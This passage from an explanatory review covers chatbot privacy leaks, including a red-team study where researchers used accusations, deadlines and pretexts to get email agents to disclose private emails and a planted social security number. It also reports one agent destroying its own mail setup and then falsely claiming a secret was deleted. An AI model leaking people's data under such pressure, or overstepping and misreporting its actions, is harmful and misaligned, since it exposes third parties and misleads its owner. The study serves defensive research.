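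Interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support suggest another reason. Kwesi and colleagues (2025) found that participants knew they were sharing very sensitive information but struggled to imagine what harm could come of it years later. According to Gumusel and colleagues' summary of the study, users also mistook the chatbot's human-like empathy for accountability. A therapist who breaches confidentiality can lose their licence, but a chatbot's sympathetic tone does not give its operator a duty of confidentiality. This matches the trial by Zhan and colleagues, in which the sympathetic chatbot seemed less risky even though it was collecting data.

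In group chats, one person's misunderstanding of a chatbot's access can expose everyone else. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which many people underestimated how much the chatbots in their groups could see, including deleted messages. Even well-informed users usually kept using the chatbots because they found them useful.

### How these samples differ from ordinary use

People chose which conversations to share by link, so the most intimate ones are probably missing. Mollaeefar and colleagues therefore regard their 8 per cent figure as a lower bound. This is plausible but not certain, because their detector also raised false alarms, and people may be especially likely to share work that contains names and addresses, such as a CV they want a friend to check.

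Health accounted for less than 4 per cent of the privacy issues in the shared conversations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 300 ChatGPT users, 45 per cent said they used it for medical advice. The first figure is a share of disclosures and the second is a share of people, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people share few of their medical conversations through public links.

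WildChat has a different bias. It gave people free, anonymous access to a chatbot, which may have attracted those with something to hide. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a few very active users made story writing the most common task in an unfiltered sample. When they limited the sample to one conversation per IP address, requests for explanations were the most common.

Paid participants may disclose more or less than ordinary users. They may trust a university with details they would withhold from a company, but many have no real problem to solve and so have less reason to confide. Everyone in the trial by Zhan and colleagues had already completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific, so they were used to answering strangers' questions about themselves. Many nevertheless lied to the chatbot about details that Prolific already held. Because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at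 random, the differences between the designs are more reliable than the total amounts disclosed. Each person had only one session, so the trial can't show what people would tell a sympathetic chatbot after months of daily use.

Donated histories avoid some of these problems. The participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used their right under European law to request their data from OpenAI, then gave it to the researchers. They had typed the messages for their own purposes, and they donated whole histories instead of choosing which conversations to publish. But they were paid $5, and people willing to sell their chat history at that price may care less about privacy than those who refuse.

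## Incidents and live tests: who was exposed and what followed

Most of the people whose secrets leaked in the experiments were invented, so those leaks harmed nobody. Evidence of a leak's consequences has to come from chatbots that people already use. Reporters have tested several of these products, and other leaks became known when strangers began calling someone's phone. In nearly all of these cases, the chatbot gave out the information at the first request. The main exception is a laboratory test of live agents.

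### Agents that managed email

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents. Each agent ran day and night on a separate virtual machine, with an email account, stored memories and a connection to Discord, a messaging service. Four agents used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an *owner*, who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could also write to it.

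One researcher obtained 124 email records from Ash, an agent he did not own. The conversation began with a problem about lost emails. Ash suggested several ways round it, but he rejected them all. He then accused Ash of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. He wrote that time was running out and that he also needed access to the emails of people unconnected with him. He then asked for a file listing every email since the previous day, saying a list would be faster to filter. Ash sent the file, which gave the sender and subject of each email. Most of the emails had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text as well, Ash sent the contents of nine unrelated emails.

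His accusation resembles the complaint that Agarwal and colleagues tested, which made eight of ten models leak more than simple repetition did. But nobody sent Ash the same request without the accusation and the deadline, so it is unclear how much either contributed. Pressure may not have been necessary, because two other agents, Mira and Doug, did most of what non-owners asked, even when the request had no clear reason. They listed and transferred files and disclosed emails that may have been private. They refused requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files.

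When a researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug declined because the request seemed suspicious, but revealed the owner's private email address in doing so.

In the case closest to the clinic example, Shapira and colleagues invented an owner for an agent called Jarvis and planted the owner's social security number, bank account number and medical details in ordinary emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

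The researcher who obtained this information described a made-up project, mentioned the owner by name and said that his whole team would be writing to Jarvis. Citing a deadline, he asked for a list of all emails from a 12-hour period, and Jarvis listed six. He then asked for the text and a summary of each, and the reply included the social security number and the bank account number. The email itself was only a shop's short answer to the owner, but Jarvis added the details from the earlier correspondence, apparently to explain what the shop was answering.

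Jarvis seems to have reacted more to the mention of a social security number than to who would receive it. While setting up the test, the researchers had to send some of the emails themselves because Jarvis refused to include such details even when told to. A stranger later got the same details because he never mentioned them in his request. Maria's manager also avoided naming the information he wanted, asking instead what she should do before her visit.

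Without pressing further, he asked Jarvis to check whether it had left anything out, and it returned 18 conversations instead of six. One of the additional conversations contained a personal secret about another member of the research team.

Ash's handling of a different secret shows why an agent's reports of its own actions need checking. A researcher gave Ash a fictional password to keep confidential. Ash revealed that the secret existed, though not the password itself, and she asked it to delete her email. It had no tool for deleting emails, and after she pressed it repeatedly and confirmed the step twice, it wiped its own email setup. It then reported that the secret was deleted, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall the mail software. The next day Ash published a post about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

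The owner's identity and the password were fictional, so these leaks did not expose anyone's real bank account or password. The test was designed to find failures, and Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how often agents fail. They also describe attempts that did not work, including one in which an agent resisted social engineering. The agents had very broad permissions, such as unrestricted use of commands on their machines, so an agent with access to fewer emails could have leaked less.

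### Home addresses from Grok

*Doxxing* is revealing where someone lives, or other identifying details, without their consent. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, by Harrison Dupré (December 2025), describes how the news site Futurism tested Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. The reporters gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Some requests contained only a first name, a last name and the word "address".

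| What Grok returned | Number of names |
|---|---|
| Current home address, immediately | 10 |
| Former home address | 7 |
| Work address | 4 |
| Details of other people instead | about 12 |
| Flat refusal | 1 |

These figures add up to 34, so either the "dozen" in the last group of answers is approximate or one case was counted twice. Grok tried to answer almost every request. The reporters asked only for one person's address each time, but the replies often included phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. One reply named several of a person's children.

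Grok did not refuse, which shows that a chatbot can disclose private information without urgency, role-play or persistence from the questioner. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests and cited privacy. All four products could presumably have found similar information, which suggests that the companies had made different choices about training, filtering or the instructions given to the model.

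The addresses probably came from the web. Many sites collect addresses, phone numbers and other records about Americans, and Harrison Dupré describes these sites as crowded and hard to search. Grok seemed able to combine their entries with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. The information was already available, but Grok made it much easier to find. The fact that an address is already available does not by itself settle whether a chatbot may repeat it.

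In about a dozen cases, Grok returned addresses for the wrong people, often as a list of people with similar names. This can be dangerous too, because someone looking for a former partner could turn up at a stranger's house. In two cases, Grok showed the reporters two such lists side by side, with a prompt to choose one. Developers often use choices like this to train their models. If xAI did so here, choosing the more detailed list would have helped train Grok to disclose more.

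The test produced correct addresses for ten of the 33 names, or 30 per cent, but that percentage is not a reliable estimate for the public at large. Even if the reporters had picked the names at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 47 per cent. People who have moved often or have common names may be harder to find. Harrison Dupré does not report any misuse of the addresses obtained in the test. xAI's terms of service prohibited using Grok to violate a person's privacy. The company did not respond to Futurism's questions.

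### Later tests of several chatbots

After the Grok reports, the privacy organisation EPIC asked other chatbots (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI) whether they could provide someone's home address. All four refused, "at least immediately". The question did not name anyone, so the refusals are weak evidence that these chatbots would protect a named person.

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on people whose phone numbers chatbots had given to strangers. Her article prompted Novak (2026) to ask five chatbots for his own number, a test he describes in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*. He wrote for the technology site Gizmodo, so his name and work email address were easy to find. The table shows how persistently he questioned the chatbots.

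| Chatbot | Pressure or pretext | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | Gave his former phone number and former address |
| Grok | Repeated pleas about a life-or-death situation | Refused |
| Claude | A claim that he had once had the number and forgotten it | Refused |
| Perplexity | Repeated requests | Refused the number but gave his username on the messaging app Signal |
| Gemini | None reported | Refused the number but gave two email addresses that he had made public |

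Only ChatGPT, which he had not pressured, disclosed a private phone number. It had apparently found the number in a PDF of a government records request he made in 2016. It warned that it could not verify whether the number was still in use. The warning was sensible, but it would not have helped him if he had kept the number. When he asked for another number for himself in California, ChatGPT gave him the number of a different man with the same name.

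Novak also gave the chatbots a phone number and asked whose it was. Gemini correctly named him, and none of the others would identify the owner. A chatbot may identify a number's owner even if it refuses to give out a person's number. Novak gives this particular number out freely, so he did not object, but someone who uses a number to sell furniture anonymously might object to a buyer learning their name.

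The refusals by Grok, Claude and Perplexity show that persistence does not always work. They are weak evidence that it would never work, because Novak tried a few simple appeals about one person, while Das and colleagues simulated questioners who could adapt over a long conversation.

Grok's refusal doesn't prove that xAI had fixed the problem found in December. Novak asked for a phone number, while Futurism had asked for addresses, and he is a journalist rather than a private individual. Grok refused even though it recognised that he was asking for his own number, which may mean that it refuses requests for phone numbers in general. Finding out what had changed would require repeating the December test with the same names and wording.

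Neither EPIC nor Novak reports running the same request many times, so one refusal does not show that the next user would also be refused. The companies have since released newer models, and the results may not apply to them.

### Private numbers presented as business numbers

In many of the phone-number cases, the person asking wanted to reach a company, and the chatbot gave them a number that belonged to someone else. Guo's cases included a software developer in Israel who, according to Novak, began receiving customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Guo also covered work by Yael Eiger and two collaborators on using chatbots to find personal information. That work is still under way, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

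A similar thing happened to the Spanish engineer whose case divided experts over whether the chatbot had recalled or invented his number. It began in August 2026, when an angry customer of an online pharmacy messaged him on WhatsApp to demand a refund for an eight-day-old order. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono…*).

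Other people then contacted the engineer about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. A Russian man looking for work as a cook got the engineer's number from ChatGPT and wrote to him, thinking it was a restaurant's. In most of the other cases where the engineer could identify the source, it was Gemini Flash. He received at least eight messages or calls between August and October.

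The error also compromised the privacy of a woman who messaged the engineer. She asked for prices and information about a gynaecological treatment and described her symptoms, in a message that included her name and photograph. She had meant to contact a clinic, but the chatbot had given her the wrong number. Although the chatbot revealed nothing about her itself, its mistake led her to disclose health information to a stranger. The engineer blocked her number straight away, but a less scrupulous recipient could have kept the message or replied as if he were the clinic.

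It is still unknown how his number got into the answers. The engineer has had it since 2021 and suspects that a company may have used it before him. Radar Digital reports that Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, also thinks the number may once have appeared on commercial web pages and entered the data behind the chatbots. Google suggested that Gemini may have made the number up. If so, Gemini did not disclose a stored fact about the engineer, though he still received the calls.

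In a June 2025 case, a user in the UK asked Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number, according to *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. He had not pressured the assistant or asked about a person. *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline* (Belanger, 2025) reports that the number's owner had it on a business website. The assistant may have taken it from the web, but the report doesn't establish that it did.

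The user put pressure on the assistant only after the leak, by challenging it about the number. Fabbri, in *Meta’s Chatbot Shares Private Phone Number by Mistake*, reports that it contradicted itself repeatedly. Belanger suggests that its training may have led it to tell white lies when users tried to correct it. A simpler explanation is that a language model usually has no record of where a number came from. When asked for the source, it writes a plausible explanation, and it may write a different one when pressed. Its answers are therefore poor evidence of whether the number came from training data, a search or a guess.

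### How companies responded

The explanation a company gives affects what the exposed person can do. If the model made the number up, there is no web page to remove, and the company would have to stop the chatbot from giving out that number.

Google told The Independent that it had safeguards to keep personal content out of its search engine's AI features, and tools for requesting removal. It said it reviews all requests and acts when it can verify that the content appeared and broke its policies. But Cuthbertson (2026), in *AI gave me your number*, also quotes a person who had formally asked Google to block their number and received no response. An exposed person may struggle to give Google the proof it requires, because the answer containing the number appears on someone else's screen. The Spanish engineer could identify Gemini as the source only because callers sent him screenshots or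 told him where they had got his number.

ClearNym, which sells a service that removes people's data from the web, told Cuthbertson that years of trade in personal data were to blame. Data brokers are a plausible source of some of the details, but ClearNym has a commercial interest in blaming them, and it offered no evidence about any individual number.

### Documented and feared harm

Unwanted contact is the best-documented harm. The person who complained to Google in a Reddit post had received calls for over a month from people looking for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith. The callers said that Google's AI had given them the number. The person wrote that their phone did not stop ringing and that the calls were completely disrupting their daily life. They called this harassment, though the callers wanted a service and did not mean to bother anyone.

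Meta's chatbot had been giving strangers the phone number of a Business Insider reporter, according to Futurism. Strangers from several countries added him to a WhatsApp group and began asking him questions in Spanish. One of them had saved his number under the name "Meta AI". It remained unclear why the chatbot had given out his number.

Fraud cases are documented as well, but in most of them the chatbot leaked nobody's personal data. heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* describes a Canadian who asked Meta AI whether a phone number belonged to Facebook's support staff. The chatbot assured him that it did, but the number led to fraudsters, and Meta does not offer users telephone support. The victim was the man who asked, and the fraudsters were willing to have the number shared.

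Cuthbertson describes how criminals can deliberately cause such answers. They post false customer service numbers in places like Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, along with phrases people are likely to search for. A chatbot may then give out one of these numbers as an airline's reservations line. Virgin Media O2, a British phone company, reported in April 2026 that AI tools had given millions of people in the UK fake customer service numbers. This shows that the danger to people who ask for numbers is widespread, but not how many private individuals have had their numbers disclosed. Someone whose number a chatbot wrongly assigns to a bank could use the mistake to defraud callers, though none of the people in these reports did.

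Stalking is a credible danger because a stalker can use an accurate current address to find someone, and Grok gave out ten such addresses in the test with very little effort from the user. None of these reports identifies a person whom a stalker found through a chatbot, although Futurism asked its readers to report such cases.

Loss of trust is also hard to establish from these cases. Radar Digital reports that the engineer's greatest concern is not knowing whom the chatbots might give his number to next. He also had reason to worry that people would associate him with businesses he had nothing to do with. None of the reports measured whether the incidents made other users trust chatbots less.

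Some would count the disclosure itself as harm, whatever happens next. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, another entry in the same database, classifies the Grok case as "a realized harm" because the chatbot had already given out private information, which is consistent with contextual integrity. But counting incidents this way doesn't measure how many people were harassed, defrauded or attacked.

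### Why incident reports cannot give rates

Incident reports can't be used to calculate a leak rate, because they give neither the number of leaks nor the number of occasions on which a leak could have happened. The reports on the Spanish engineer establish that at least eight people contacted him, but not how many received his number. About 16 people received it if half of them got in touch, and about 400 if one in fifty did. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people asked for a business number in the same period and got the right one.

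The leaks that become known are also unrepresentative. When a chatbot gives a wrong number for a business, the number's owner finds out because confused customers call. A victim is unlikely to find out that a chatbot gave a stalker their correct home address, since the stalker has no reason to tell them. Public reports may therefore contain many irritating mistakes and few of the most dangerous disclosures, even if dangerous disclosures are common. The lack of a confirmed stalking case is only weak evidence that there has been none.

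Press coverage can also make one event look like several. The OECD entry on Grok lists five articles from Spanish-language outlets, dated 5 to 8 December 2025. Three have almost the same headline, and all five appear to concern the findings that Futurism had just published. Counting articles would measure how widely a story spread, and a well-known company is likely to attract more coverage than an obscure one. AI wrote the OECD entry's summary and its reasons for classifying the case.

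Live tests at least have a known number of attempts, but the testers choose whom to ask about and how hard to try. Futurism's 33 names, Novak's questions about himself and the two weeks of attacks by Shapira and colleagues therefore can't be combined into an average risk. The chatbot companies could estimate the risk better by taking a random sample of real requests for contact details, checking whom each number or address in the replies belonged to, and publishing the share of replies that exposed a private person.

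## What data-protection law requires and what remedies users have

Many of the people exposed in those incidents could do little except fill in a company's request form. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people enforceable rights, and it also binds companies outside Europe that offer services to people there. Each EU country has a data-protection authority that enforces the GDPR and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations.

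### Who is responsible for a leak

Most duties fall on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf. The clinic chose to connect its chatbot to patients' records, so it is the controller for Maria's record. The developer is usually the clinic's processor when its model reads that record to write a reply, but it is a controller for training the model, because it chose the training data and the purpose. When Grok or Gemini answers the public directly, the company that trained the model also runs the chatbot, so it is the controller for both the training and the conversations.

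The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, and this exemption may cover someone who looks up a former partner's address. Maria's manager would find it hard to rely on it, since he was asking as her employer. Some countries also punish the asker. In the UK, for example, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the controller's consent.

The manager's deception does not automatically excuse the clinic. In a 2023 case about hackers who broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the controller has to prove its security measures were appropriate, so Maria would not have to work out what went wrong inside the chatbot. The court also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate.

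### What the clinic had to do

Under the duty of *data minimisation*, the clinic may use only the data it needs for a given purpose. A chatbot that books appointments needs the list of free times, but rarely the type of scan a patient is having. In the hospital audit by Das and colleagues, the assistant's context contained the family medical history that the assistant was supposed to withhold from the insurer. Leaving that history out would have prevented the leaks, however skilled the questioner. *Data protection by design* requires controllers to build in such limits from the start.

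The clinic must also keep the data secure, with measures that suit the risk, the available technology and the cost. One such measure is instructing the model not to reveal confidential information. But testers have extracted such information from many models despite these instructions, so a clinic would struggle to defend relying on an instruction alone to protect health records, especially when it could require patients to log in.

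The duty of accuracy matters most when a chatbot gives out wrong information. If it presents a private person's phone number as a pharmacy's, it makes a false statement involving that person's data, whether it found the number on an old web page or made it up.

A *personal data breach* is a security breach that leads, even accidentally, to harm such as the loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The reply about Maria's scan would probably qualify. The clinic must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell Maria if the risk to her is high. These duties offer little protection if nobody at the clinic reads the chatbot's logs, because the clinic may never become aware of the leak.

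### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Maria's record is clearly personal data, and the GDPR can apply to a chatbot's replies, but whether a model's weights contain personal data is disputed. If they do, keeping or sharing a copy of the model falls under the GDPR, and people may have rights over what it has memorised.

Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not store personal data. Its example was a German sentence saying that a woman called Mia Müller had lied. A model splits her name into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how fragments tend to follow one another across all the training text. The authority argued that neither the fragments nor these relationships are information about Mia Müller, unlike a vehicle identification number or an IP address,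 which exists to identify a particular car or device.

HmbBfDI also responded to the experiments in which models reproduced training data. Under European case law, data counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority argued that extraction takes expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results, and might be illegal. One research team had reported spending only $200 on queries, but the authority replied that this figure left out the researchers' labour and the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

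The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view five months later. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining the data of any person in the training data is insignificant, whether by extracting it directly from the model or, intentionally or not, through queries. Authorities must consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and who has access to the model. A model open to the public may therefore need stronger evidence than one used only by a company's staff.

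The opinion guides the national authorities but leaves them to judge each model on its own facts. According to DLA Piper (2026), France's authority, the CNIL, holds that developers are legally obliged to carry out the necessary risk analysis whenever they train a model on personal data. The law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a middle position in which the prompt identifies the person, so the answer depends on whether users of a given product are likely to type such a prompt.

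### Why longer conversations matter to the test

The Hamburg argument depends partly on extraction being difficult. If an ordinary user could obtain someone's number by chatting for ten turns, the effort would hardly be disproportionate. In the CRELT experiments with retrieval, clearing the conversation history cut disclosure by more than 70 per cent, so a developer who tested such a model only with separate messages would have greatly underestimated what a conversation could reveal.

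The EDPB warned that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. Its examples include testing whether a model reproduces training data, but it does not specify how many turns a test should last. It also requires the likelihood of disclosure to be insignificant for "any data subject", so a low average is not enough. In one CRELT run, a model disclosed the same three details in all 200 conversations. Such a model would be unsafe for the people those details describe, even if it never disclosed anyone else's.

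However, the CRELT experiments do not settle the dispute. The models had no refusal training, and the questioner opened with the header of a real Enron email, which a stranger would rarely have. Most of the contact details the models produced were not on the list. The Hamburg authority would add that a questioner without the training data can't tell which details are right, though this is weak reassurance for phone numbers, which anyone can check by calling.

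Refusal training makes a model less likely to disclose personal data in response to queries, but it may not prevent direct extraction. Ko and colleagues made aligned models reproduce more training text by training them further, which anyone with the weights could do. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore can't rely on the model's refusals in conversation to show that the model is anonymous.

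### Proposals to change the definition

In September 2025, the Court of Justice confirmed that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for an organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the EDPB and the EU's data-protection supervisor objected that the change would go further than the court had and might encourage companies to look for loopholes.

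The change could affect chatbots that send masked text to an outside model. The clinic might replace Maria's name with a code and keep the key. The model's developer could then argue that the text was not personal data for the developer. But a few details about her job and illness might still identify her.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the new definition in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026. According to White, it added standards for replacing names with codes instead. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had criticised an earlier draft that also dropped the new definition, arguing that authorities had interpreted the GDPR into a "law of everything". The existing definition still applies, and the Council can't begin negotiating the final text until the European Parliament has agreed its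 own position.

The governments' text would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" because the text would generally presume that a company's interest in using data for AI is legitimate. The text would keep the right to object, but noyb doesn't consider this a real safeguard because the right already exists. If the text became law, it would be harder to argue that a developer had trained its model unlawfully, but the clinic would still have to keep Maria's record secure.

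### What regulators and courts have done

In the best-known European case against a chatbot developer, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 after a software fault exposed some users' data. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI responded within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, introducing an age check and letting people opt out of having their data used for training.

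In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had begun training its models without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly, lacked adequate age checks and had failed to notify the Garante of the 2023 breach. Chiara (2025) also lists accuracy among the principles OpenAI violated. The case was not about a user persuading ChatGPT to disclose someone's details, so even if the fine had stood, it would have left largely open how the law applies to such disclosures.

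On 18 March 2026, Rome's ordinary court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's *one-stop shop*, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings in January 2024, and three weeks later Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish authority.

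The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for this distinction and said it would create uncertainty about which authority was in charge. Because the court decided the case on this point alone, it did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* calls the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the period when ChatGPT was launched. When the court annulled the fine, no other European authority had published a final decision on that period, and the Garante could still appeal.

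Complaints about ChatGPT's replies have mostly concerned false statements. The Cross-Border Data Forum mentions a complaint by a security researcher in Poland about invented biographical details, and another by noyb in Austria in 2024. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a child murderer.

The Irish authority has acted several times over Grok. In August 2024, it asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. The authority opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025 and another in February 2026 into sexualised images of real people that Grok had generated. These actions concern training and images, not the home addresses that Grok gave to Futurism's reporters.

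### How US law treats public information

The United States has no general federal privacy law. If the clinic were American, the federal health-privacy law would forbid it from telling Maria's manager about the scan. Maria could not sue under that law and would have to complain to the government instead. Around twenty states have general privacy laws, which mainly cover larger businesses.

These state laws usually exclude "publicly available" information. California's exclusion covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes the person or the mass media lawfully made public. Much of the home-address information Grok found could therefore fall outside the law. In Europe, by contrast, an address remains personal data even if it is on a public website, and a company that repeats it needs a legal basis.

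California treats AI models more strictly than Hamburg does. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported that the Hamburg paper had intensified an international debate about memorised data. A few weeks later, California amended its law to state that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But the right to deletion applies only to information that a business collected from the person, so it doesn't clearly cover text that a developer copied from the web.

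American law also offers little remedy for false replies. In 2025, a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over ChatGPT's false accusation against him, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist who received the reply had not believed it.

### Whether compiling public details creates a new harm

In 1989, the US Supreme Court allowed the FBI to withhold a summary of a man's criminal record, even though many of the entries were public in local courthouses. It reasoned that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered records. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about Google in 2014. It held that a search engine has duties of its own, even when the original pages are lawful, because a search for someone's name produces a structured profile that would otherwise be very hard to assemble. A chatbot goes further than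 a search engine by reading the pages and combining their contents into an answer.

Nissenbaum's theory also supports this view. A neighbour knows where Maria lives because they share a street, but a stranger who gets her address, workplace and relatives' names in one reply has information from several settings, each with its own norms for sharing it. The harm can be severe. In 2020, a gunman who had compiled a file on a New Jersey judge went to her home and killed her son. The state then gave judges, prosecutors and police officers the right to have their home addresses removed from the internet.

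Opponents reply that a fact doesn't become secret because it is tedious to look up, and that the same search can help someone find a lost relative or check a landlord. Even if every chatbot refused, a determined stalker could still use people-search websites. Restrictions may also conflict with free speech. In another 1989 case, the Supreme Court ruled that a newspaper could not be held liable for printing a rape victim's name that it had lawfully obtained from a police report. Data brokers have challenged the New Jersey law on similar grounds.

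The disagreement is largely about whether the effort of searching for personal details protected anyone. It probably did, because some people who would type a name into a chatbot on impulse would not spend an afternoon cross-checking records. Nobody has measured how many attacks that effort prevented. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for details that let someone find a person's home, and weaker for a business email address that its owner published for people to use.

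### What an exposed person can do

Someone whose details have leaked should first save the chatbot's reply, along with the date, the product and the question. Under the GDPR, they can then ask the controller to give them a copy of their data, correct it, erase it or stop using it. The controller normally has a month to respond. How well these rights work depends on where the chatbot got the information.

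| Right | Memorised data | Retrieved pages | Stored chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The company can't look someone up in the weights | The company may not have kept a record of the page | Works for the user's own account |
| Correction | The company can correct replies more easily than weights | The website has to correct the page | Works for stored memories, but old messages may repeat the error |
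| Erasure | Needs retraining or another change to the model | The page remains available to other chatbots | Does not reach models already trained on the chat |
| Objection | Can keep data out of future training | Can stop one company from using the page | Can keep chats out of future training |

Memorised data is the hardest to remove. HmbBfDI holds that people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The EDPB holds that the model may contain personal data, but even then a developer can't delete one phone number from the weights as it would from a database. It could retrain the model or try *unlearning*, which alters the model to remove particular information. Filtering the replies is quicker, but the person has to give the company the number they want hidden, and the filter may miss it if the model spells it out in words.

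If a chatbot retrieved the information from a web page, it makes sense to ask the website first, since removing the page there helps against every chatbot that searches the web. People in the EU can also ask a search engine to stop showing a page in results for their name. But data brokers often copy from one another, so a deleted address may soon reappear. Californians can send a single deletion request to all the brokers registered with the state. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026, but public records are exempt.

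Users can generally delete their own stored chats, but in 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep many deleted ChatGPT conversations for several months as evidence in a copyright case. Data-protection rights are harder to use when the information is in someone else's chat. If Maria's sister has told a chatbot about Maria's pregnancy, Maria probably doesn't know that the chat exists. The company would have to search other users' conversations to find it, and showing it to Maria could violate her sister's privacy.

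Maria's right of access would help her more with the clinic than her right to erasure. Erasure would not help much because the clinic needs to keep her medical record and can't make her manager forget what he read. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people are normally entitled to know exactly who received their data, so she could ask the clinic for the conversation and for whatever it knows about the person who started it. The manager may have given a false name, though, and she would have to suspect a leak before she thought of asking.

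She could also complain to the data-protection authority free of charge, or sue for compensation. The Court of Justice has held that even a well-founded fear that someone will misuse leaked data can count as damage, though the claimant has to prove it. The authority in the clinic's own country would handle a complaint against the clinic, but a complaint against a large chatbot company may go to the authority where the company has its European base, as should have happened in the Italian case. The complainant could then wait years for a decision while the chatbot stays in operation.

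## Tests of protections built in by training

Developers can try to prevent leaks by changing how they train the model, whereas legal remedies usually come after a leak. Cleaning the training text, differential privacy and unlearning address memorised data. Other methods train the model to distinguish details in its context that it should pass on from those it should withhold.

### Cleaning the training text

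A developer can run a program over the training text to delete phone numbers and addresses. The developer can also remove repeated documents, because a model memorises text more readily when the training data contains more copies of it. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, cite earlier research in which models almost never memorised a passage that occurred only once.

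Removing identical documents from the training data doesn't protect someone whose phone number appears at the end of 500 different emails. A program that searches for phone numbers will also miss a sentence about someone's pregnancy.

Google filtered some personal information out of the training text for Gemma 2, one of its small open models. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports that Gemma 2 still reproduced some of its training text when given the openings of training passages. The test didn't include an unfiltered Gemma 2 for comparison, so it can't show how much the filtering helped. It also used single prompts, not conversations.

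### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are identical except that one of them lacks a single record. A training method M, which involves some randomness, is differentially private if the following holds for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

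The parameter ε (epsilon) bounds the factor by which one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) allows a tiny excess over that bound.

Suppose Maria's phone number is in one record, and a model trained without that record would have a one in a million chance of producing the number. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the record can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. If ε is 10, the limit is about 2.2 per cent, plus δ.

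The guarantee covers anything people later do with the model, including questioning it for a hundred turns. A lucky guess is more likely over a hundred turns than in one, but training on the record still can't multiply that chance by more than 7.4.

In private training, the software calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a set size. It then adds the changes together and mixes in random noise to hide what any single example contributed. The noise also makes learning less efficient. *VaultGemma*, Google Research's post announcing the model of that name, explains that private training is less stable and needs much larger batches of text and more computation.

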